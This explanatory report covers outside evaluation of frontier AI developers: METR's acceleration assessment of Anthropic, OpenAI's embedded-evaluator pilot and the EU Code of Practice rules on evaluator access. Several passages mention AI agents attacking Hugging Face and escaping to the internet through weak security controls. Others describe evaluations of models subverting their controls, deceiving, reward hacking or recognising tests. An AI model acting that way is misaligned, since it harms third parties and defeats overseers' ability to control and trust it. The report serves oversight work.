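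METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They also saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected.

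Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that can be graded. The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how quickly that number rose before and after October 2025. If it had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, an acceleration of 1.9 would mean it was now rising by 19.

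| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analyses of the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choices about which models to include or how to treat task difficulty. Most of the alternative choices fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because the index understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. A slow period before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it was.

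METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in computing power for training. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas with AI's help, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish, and many of the extra experiments may lead nowhere.

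AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

Some news coverage left out these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) introduced the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate covers only tasks with gradable results, and METR was unsure how far it applies to more open-ended work.

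### What Anthropic had told the public in August

Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration lower. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less conviction than before, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

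METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR put one leading indicator in the private figures at 1.97, so it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

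The November estimate does not by itself prove the August statement wrong, because Anthropic compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. The stronger criticism is that Anthropic gave the public a firmer answer than it gave METR. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and METR thought the models Anthropic had in July might already have crossed it.

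Nobody had required this check. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The policy applies whether a company observes the acceleration or only expects it, and Anthropic said it based its statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not say that its current models had met the threshold, so it stopped short of accepting METR's suggestion about the July models. The timing suggests that METR's work may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public and had legal reasons to disclose important facts.

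### What Anthropic could remove

Anthropic's power over METR's reports did not shrink steadily as METR's access grew.

| Published | METR's work | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot review | Review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | Anthropic changed nothing |
| May 2026 | Review on automated research | Redaction, and a veto over the whole review | Anthropic used neither power |
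| May 2026 | Frontier Risk Report | Approval of non-public evidence, but no editorial control | METR said that any other redactions that mattered were noted in the report |
| September 2026 | Summary of tests on Mythos 5.1 | Editing of METR's draft | METR approved the final text |
| November 2026 | Assessment of acceleration | Redaction of any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

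The veto in the May review was part of a pilot arrangement, and METR said at the time that it wanted to limit companies to redactions in future. By November, METR had also secured the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing information. This makes it harder for a company to remove inconvenient evidence unnoticed, but readers still cannot judge that evidence for themselves.

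In November, METR used this right to publish a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In May, METR had recommended that Anthropic report this type of evidence because it could give earlier warning than a survey. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Another expert might have interpreted much of the withheld evidence differently.

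Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

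This argument has some merit, since a company that thinks AI is advancing too quickly has a good reason not to publish ways of making it advance faster. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much of the material would have helped a rival. In its reviews of October 2025 and March 2026, METR had judged the company's redactions largely reasonable. In November it recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

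### Evidence that outsiders cannot inspect

Six weeks earlier, a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity had explained why such reliance is a problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because the companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Cotra concludes that evaluators should work more like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

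Cotra gives several reasons for publishing the evidence. Companies rarely share details with competitors in private, so they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from what is public. Scientists outside the industry need the evidence to help set standards, and they have less to gain than company employees from going faster. Published evidence also lets people judge the evaluators' work. If an evaluator announces only a conclusion, nobody can tell whether its investigation was rigorous or lenient, and a company can choose the more lenient firm.

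Outsiders would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Cotra thinks METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this ideal. The November assessment was much further from it, because its central conclusion depended on judgement and most of the best evidence was missing. Cotra accepts that companies will need some redactions to protect intellectual property. However, the argument about evaluating the evaluators applies most strongly to reports like the November assessment, where readers have to rely on METR's reputation instead of the evidence.

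### Is METR independent enough?

Whether that reputation is enough depends partly on METR's relationship with Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published days after Amodei's pledge, answers with a flat no.

The most serious objection concerns social ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the standards for financial auditors, who would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audited. Gyges suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result.

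METR disclosed one conflict of interest in November. A member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The review was a sensible precaution, but the case also shows how small the field is, since the people best qualified to examine Anthropic are often people it would like to hire.

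Gyges also doubts that METR, with about 35 employees, could keep track of a company that employs thousands. The size of the November team, two and a half people, gives this doubt some support. Even six people with full access would have to limit themselves to a few questions. A larger staff would help, but it would not resolve the objection about social ties.

Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but Gyges objects that METR uses the company's models for free and has received grants traceable to Anthropic investors.

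Political critics attack evaluators for a different tie, to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long supported research on AI risk. This criticism implies the opposite bias from Gyges's, because an evaluator who shares the movement's fears about AI might be too alarmist, rather than too lenient towards friends at Anthropic. METR's reviews do not clearly show either bias, since METR has agreed each time that the risk was low but has found fault with Anthropic's argument for that conclusion. This does not rule out leniency, because a lenient evaluator could also criticise a company's reasoning and still endorse its conclusions.

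Gyges considers the fact that the arrangement is voluntary the least of the objections, but it may be the hardest to answer. Anthropic can ask METR to leave, whereas bank supervisors have legal authority to be there. METR acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

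## OpenAI's pilot with four outside evaluators

On September 12, 2026, after Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. In November, OpenAI reached agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Many AI safety researchers think the terms fall far short of the promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

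Leaders of other companies, including Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, had joined in by September 18. OpenAI also made separate commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI presents the November pilot as fulfilling the Accord and does not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the Accord, but suspects that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's stronger pledge.

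*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's own principles for outside assessment, published ten days after the pledge. The principles centre on the safety case, a structured argument that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. A safety case consists of specific claims that can be tested against evidence, and it must include its assumptions and the remaining risk. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence supports the claims and whether staff kept to the conditions. This gives evaluators a definite question to answer, but OpenAI writes the claims they check.

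### The open letter's five conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on September 18, a few days after the companies made their promises. The signatories set five minimum conditions. The first is independence, which in their view also rules out any payment or reward that depends on the evaluator's findings.

Second, companies should bring in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff. Third, evaluators should be open about their methods and findings, the access they had, and the terms they worked under. Nondisclosure agreements should be limited, and evaluators should be able to speak to the company's board without going through its managers.

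The fourth condition is protection from retaliation, so that an evaluator who reaches an unflattering conclusion doesn't have to fear a lawsuit or the loss of its funding. The fifth is access equal to that of highly privileged employees, including access to offices, tools and data, and candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.

The signatories cite AEF-1, the Forum's *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, as an example of how to turn such conditions into a standard. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, which should make that work easier to compare with other evaluations.

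Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules are full of loopholes. The rules don't cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers, and they let an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who co-founds an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. While he is evaluating his old company, it offers him a job at four times his salary.

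The example is exaggerated, although Anthropic did offer a job to one member of METR's team. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot stop a company from using future access to influence an evaluator's current work. For instance, Transluce plans a fuller assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, but the two have not settled the details, so Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI while it writes its first report. A guaranteed second assessment would reduce that incentive, but no disclosure form would remove it.

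### What each evaluator will examine

OpenAI announced the agreements on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator has its own assignment.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
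| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) | A handful of models with their full chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |

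Apollo Research has six people working for four months, the largest assignment among those whose size is public. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four areas, which OpenAI has turned into claims for Apollo to test. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The first three depend partly on the last, because evaluators who cannot detect such reasoning may also miss the subversion. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims.

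METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, and run experiments to draw out bad behaviour. It has more freedom than it did when investigating the Hugging Face incident. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents.

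Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's models and tests. Examining the tests is useful because a company can report good results from a test that was unlikely to detect the problem. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the lab may also run some of its own tests.

Goodfire's role is harder to classify as oversight. It studies the internal workings of models, and OpenAI says the findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers to use in improving safety. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Even so, a company that OpenAI recently wanted to buy, and whose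 findings in the pilot are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, is poorly placed to examine OpenAI.

Charnock and colleagues recommended in September that embedded assessments cover at least model alignment, the monitoring of internal agents, and the security controls and permissions that limit what those agents can do. The pilot covers alignment well and will cover monitoring if METR's assessment of it goes ahead. None of the four main assignments focuses on security controls and permissions, although weak security controls allowed OpenAI's agents to reach the internet in the summer.

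### The rules inside OpenAI

Under OpenAI's protocols, the company and the evaluator first agree on a question and the material needed to answer it. This scope can change as the work goes on. Transluce can ask for more access at any time, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. An unreasonable refusal would therefore embarrass OpenAI somewhat, but Transluce would still lack the evidence.

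The evaluators work on site in a secure environment. OpenAI provides Transluce's devices and workspace and pays for computing power, but pays no fee. It must also approve each member of Transluce's staff, and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems or conflicts of interest. These grounds are sensible, but a company could also use them to keep out a known critic, and outsiders would find that hard to detect.

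OpenAI approves a list of employees Apollo's evaluators can speak to. If another employee approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, NPR reports. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, a step the protocols call attestation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two days. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the system's logs. If there are no logs, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

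A fair reason for such a rule is that employees can be mistaken, and publishing an error would be unfair to the company. But OpenAI's rule is stricter than the practice of evaluators in other fields, who handle that risk by checking a claim with a second witness or labelling it as one person's account. The rule matters most for events that left no record.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take concerns directly to the committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but is part of the wider organisation under examination, and Transluce cannot appeal to a regulator or outside arbitrator.

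The protocols also provide for disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. In other fields, a cooling-off period is usually a wait before moving between an examiner and the company it examines. Its value depends on its length, because a wait of a few weeks would hardly change the incentives of an evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI.

Before publication, OpenAI gets time to fix problems and can request redactions. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce's unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, so some people with authority over the company will see any evidence withheld from the public.

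These rules are more open than OpenAI's earlier ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers, who needed written approval before publishing anything. The contract terms were also confidential, so testers could not freely explain the conditions of their work. Apollo and Transluce have both secured the right to explain theirs.

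### Comparison with the five conditions

The table compares the pilot with the open letter's conditions and also includes Anthropic's arrangement with METR and its other evaluators. "Unknown" means that the answer cannot be determined from the accounts cited here.

| Condition | OpenAI's pilot | Anthropic's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Partly met. Transluce takes no fee and controls its report, but OpenAI approves its staff, and Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. | Partly met. METR takes no fee, but Accenture and Anthropic are both investing heavily in their joint work on evaluation. |
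| Several evaluators | Partly met. There are four organisations, but all concentrate on alignment and related safeguards. | Partly met. METR, Accenture and SecureBio bring different expertise, but only METR's access is well documented. |
| Transparency | Partly met. Evaluators can describe their limits, but Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models. | Partly met. METR can say what is missing, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative in November. |
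| Protection from retaliation | Unknown. Transluce can complain to a board committee, but this does not guarantee its funding or future access. | Unknown. Anthropic can end the arrangement. |
| Access equal to that of privileged staff | Unmet. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. | Partly met. Six METR employees reportedly have almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. |

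The two companies differ most on access.

The most worrying term in OpenAI's pilot is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but its public report can cover only released ones. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an internal-only model, and METR was able to publish its findings about them. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal model this winter, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee but not the public.

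OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping unreleased products secret, since a competitor could learn from a description of what the products can do. Delaying publication, or banning only the disclosure of capability details, would protect much of that interest.

### Can a narrow assessment give a definite answer?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx says employees help evaluators by telling them what they are missing.

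Apollo Research said that the terms of its own pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Alex Meinke, its head of research, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

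That warning is more plausible for some results than for others. Apollo needs only one clear case to disprove the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. To support the claim, it has to search widely enough that it would probably have found a case if one existed. If models attempted subversion in one of every 10,000 internal sessions, and Apollo read 5,000 sessions chosen at random, it would have only about a 39% chance of seeing an attempt, so it could conclude very little from seeing none. The chance would be lower if the sessions came from a part of the company where subversion was less likely. Transcripts from one stage of training, however many Apollo read, would not show how a model behaves when employees use it.

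The pilot is therefore better suited to finding problems than to providing trustworthy assurance that there are none. A report that finds nothing may still reassure readers, even if the evaluators say they could not look in the right places. Apollo is allowed to explain the limits of its evaluation, which helps if people who quote the report also quote those limits.

OpenAI says it bases each evaluator's access on what the assignment needs. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time.

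Testing specific claims is sound, and Apollo Research recommended it in principles published before the pilot. An evaluator with full access but no particular question could spend four months reading without reaching a conclusion. But an evaluator can focus on one claim and still have broad access to evidence. The claim about internal use, for example, covers every team that uses the models.

The lack of standards is a good reason to start with a pilot, but it does not explain why Altman promised more in September. It is also a weaker excuse now that Anthropic has given METR much broader access without waiting for a standard. Security is a better reason for restraint, since each additional person with access to unreleased models is another possible source of leaks. However, Charnock and colleagues argue that embedding evaluators allows stronger security controls than other forms of deep access,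 and OpenAI's evaluators already work on site, where the company controls the environment.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because OpenAI chose credible partners and did so voluntarily, but insists that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. Both points seem right. The follow-up with Transluce in early 2027 will be an early test of whether OpenAI is working towards the promised access or has settled for less.

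### The dismissed researchers

On October 1, six weeks before OpenAI announced the pilot, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that all three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who examined the attack.

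In an open letter on October 8, the researchers denied mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies. They wrote that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been integral to working there. OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust", and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) attributes that accusation to the three researchers.

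Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the dispute depends on information that OpenAI considers confidential. If OpenAI's account is correct, it had reason to act, since it can hardly give evaluators sensitive material if its own staff ignore the limits. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for the kind of cooperation that outside evaluation requires. The effect on their colleagues may be much the same either way, because an engineer who doesn't know exactly what the three said, or which rule they supposedly broke, has good reason to tell evaluators as little as possible.

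This matters because evaluators learn a lot from staff that they would not find in documents. The open letter's fourth condition would protect evaluators from retaliation, but it does not mention the employees who talk to them. An evaluator who loses access can move on to another project, while an employee may lose a job and struggle to find another in such a small field.

Clear rules could help some employees. Someone on OpenAI's approved list who answers a question within the agreed scope should be reasonably safe from an accusation of leaking, so the list offers some protection as well as control. But it does little for an employee who is not on the list and has noticed something wrong. That person cannot discuss the problem with Apollo in any depth until Apollo has involved OpenAI, and may decide to say nothing. If evaluators had access to Slack, they might find the same problem without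 any employee risking an accusation of leaking.

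## European Union rules on evaluators' access

OpenAI and Anthropic each set the terms on which outsiders examine them, and either company can withdraw its invitation. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models must by law assess the risks, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine those that don't. The EU's AI Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which gives developers one way to comply.

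The Code's section on outside evaluators covers only models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they expected the rules to reach about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years.

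### When a developer must use outside evaluators

Under the Act alone, a developer must evaluate its model, try to attack it and document those attempts, but its own staff can do this work. A developer that follows the Code must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model before it goes on the market. They test for each systemic risk the developer has identified, and the Code names four that every developer must consider: loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

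The Code has two exceptions. The first applies to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer already understands well. For example, a company that releases a cheaper version of a model it has fully assessed needs no outside evaluator if the new version scores no higher on benchmarks of general ability and of the risk in question, and nothing else suggests extra danger. This seems sensible when evaluators are scarce. But the company can also compare the new model with one that was on sale before the Code existed, which may never have had an outside test. Developers may also disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially raise the risk. A company could try to let several minor gains add up to a large one by comparing each model with its immediate predecessor, but it would have to justify each comparison to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises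 these models.

The second exception applies when a developer searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The search must start early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The European think tank interface had argued for much the same rule, with outside assessment by default and an exemption only after a failed four-week search. Part of its reasoning was that new evaluation organisations need some certainty of work before they enter the market. If the search fails, the developer can still release the model, but it must allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not specify how large that allowance should be.

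The Code leaves a bigger gap for models that stay inside the company. It requires only "lighter-touch" evaluations while a model is in development, and the developer can run these itself. The duty to use outside evaluators arises before a model goes on the market, so it may never apply to a model that the company does not plan to sell. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model.

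### What "appropriate" access means

The Code lists the resources that people testing a model should have, and it entitles outside evaluators to the same resources as the developer's own team.

| Resource | What the Code requires |
|---|---|
| Access to the model | "Adequate" access, including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients (which show how small internal changes would alter the output), raw output scores, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures |
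| Information | Specifications, relevant training data, test sets and earlier test results, as appropriate to the risk and the method |
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests; at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods |
| Staff | A mix of technical skill and knowledge of the risk, shown for example by a PhD, a widely used test the person designed, or three years' relevant work |
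| Support | Enough computing power and engineering help to repeat tests and fix faults that would lower the scores |

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through "best practice", "the state of the art" or more innovative methods. Best practice means what the developers of such models accept as best. If every company gave evaluators only black-box access, that could become best practice, and the companies would be setting their own standard. The other two standards go beyond common practice, but the Code does not state when a developer has to meet them. The AI Office can still object that the access was unsuitable for the risk.

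The Code's figure for time, 20 days, is more useful because anyone can compare it with the time evaluators were given. Anthropic, which signed the Code, gave Apollo Research and UK AISI less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave METR ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1. Neither case is necessarily a breach, since the Code offers 20 days only as an example and other evaluators may have had longer, but a company that allows a quarter of that time needs a good explanation.

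The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model once it is on the market, including its most capable version, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. It also bars developers from retaliating against these evaluators for their tests or findings, as long as the evaluators follow rules on matters such as customers' data and public safety. Developers can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. These terms are better for evaluators than those of OpenAI's pilot, in which Transluce may not publish any results on internal-only models. However, the Code's terms cover only models that the public can already use.

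The AI Office receives much more information than the public does. By the time a model goes on sale, the developer must send the office a report on its risks, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report must describe what access outside evaluators had and how their findings affected the decision to release the model, or explain why there were no outside evaluators. It must also include the evaluators' own reports where these are available, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A nondisclosure agreement might therefore keep an evaluator's full report from the regulator, which is odd because the rules otherwise give the regulator unredacted information.

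### Who signed

Euronews (2025) reported on August 1, 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on outside evaluators.

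Meta refused to sign. It said the rules would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking "the wrong path on AI", Euronews reported. No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories, according to TechInformed, and DeepSeek and Alibaba were still missing in September 2026.

The Act applies to all these companies if they offer their models in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that those that have not signed the Code must show by other means that they comply. Since the Act does not require outside evaluators, Meta could argue that thorough tests by its own staff are enough. The Commission might disagree, but it would have to show why, whereas it can hold OpenAI to the Code. Companies do have some reason to sign, since Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less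 scrutiny and smaller fines.

### What the Commission can do

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The Office can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. It can also demand access to the model through an interface or by other technical means, including source code.

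The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw or recall it. Some American bills would have a regulator license models before release, but the Commission does not do this. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €200 million. The Commission can also fine a developer solely for refusing to give it access to a model, which private evaluators cannot do.

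The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers have until August 2, 2027 to make older models comply. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the Commission used its enforcement powers in the four months to early December 2026, because the Act does not oblige it to announce a request for information or access.

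The Commission also needs qualified staff. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They pointed to UK AISI, which has no regulation to enforce but pays unusually well for a government body and has hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They warned that many of the best candidates would go to institutes like UK AISI unless the EU changed how it recruits. The Commission's power to appoint outside experts would help with a staff shortage, but those experts would come from the same small field.

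### Three levels of access

Because the Code does not specify what "appropriate" access involves, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels in their January 2026 paper on tests for dangerous capabilities. Each level combines access to the model with information about it, and the researchers match each level to a standard in the Code's glossary. These matches are their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change.

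| Level | What the evaluator gets | Standard in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | More innovative methods | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

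Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. An evaluator asks it 200 questions about laboratory problems and treats a score above 60% as a warning sign. The model scores 35%.

With AL1 access, this low score shows only that the evaluator did not draw out the ability with these questions in the time available. A score of 80% would have been more informative, because one convincing demonstration can refute a claim that a model lacks an ability. Black-box access can also include the chain of thought and a version of the model that does not refuse requests, which would make the low score more informative.

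At AL2, the evaluator can also see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. If the right answer to a question is a single word that the model produces 2% of the time, an evaluator who asks 50 times has only about a 64% chance of seeing it at least once, but one who can read the probabilities sees the 2% immediately. The developer might also explain which virology papers it removed from the training data and which topics its own tests left out. The evaluator can then concentrate on the gaps, and a low score becomes better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

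An evaluator with AL3 access can train the model further. If a few hours of training on related questions raise the score from 35% to 75%, the knowledge was probably still there or easy to restore, and a criminal who stole the model might be able to do the same. If the score hardly changes, the developer's claim looks much stronger. The evaluator can also check the activations for signs that the model recognised the test, which is one reason Apollo Research gives for wanting white-box access.

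Even this evaluator has learned about only one version of one model. If the developer supplied a weaker version than the one it later sold, the result could be accurate for the version tested and still mislead everyone who relied on it.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues address this problem with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the lower levels, an auditor takes more of the company's claims on trust.

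AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system and matches the best current practice. For the virus claim, an auditor at this level could report that the tested version appeared unable to help a novice, provided the company had described it honestly. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general.

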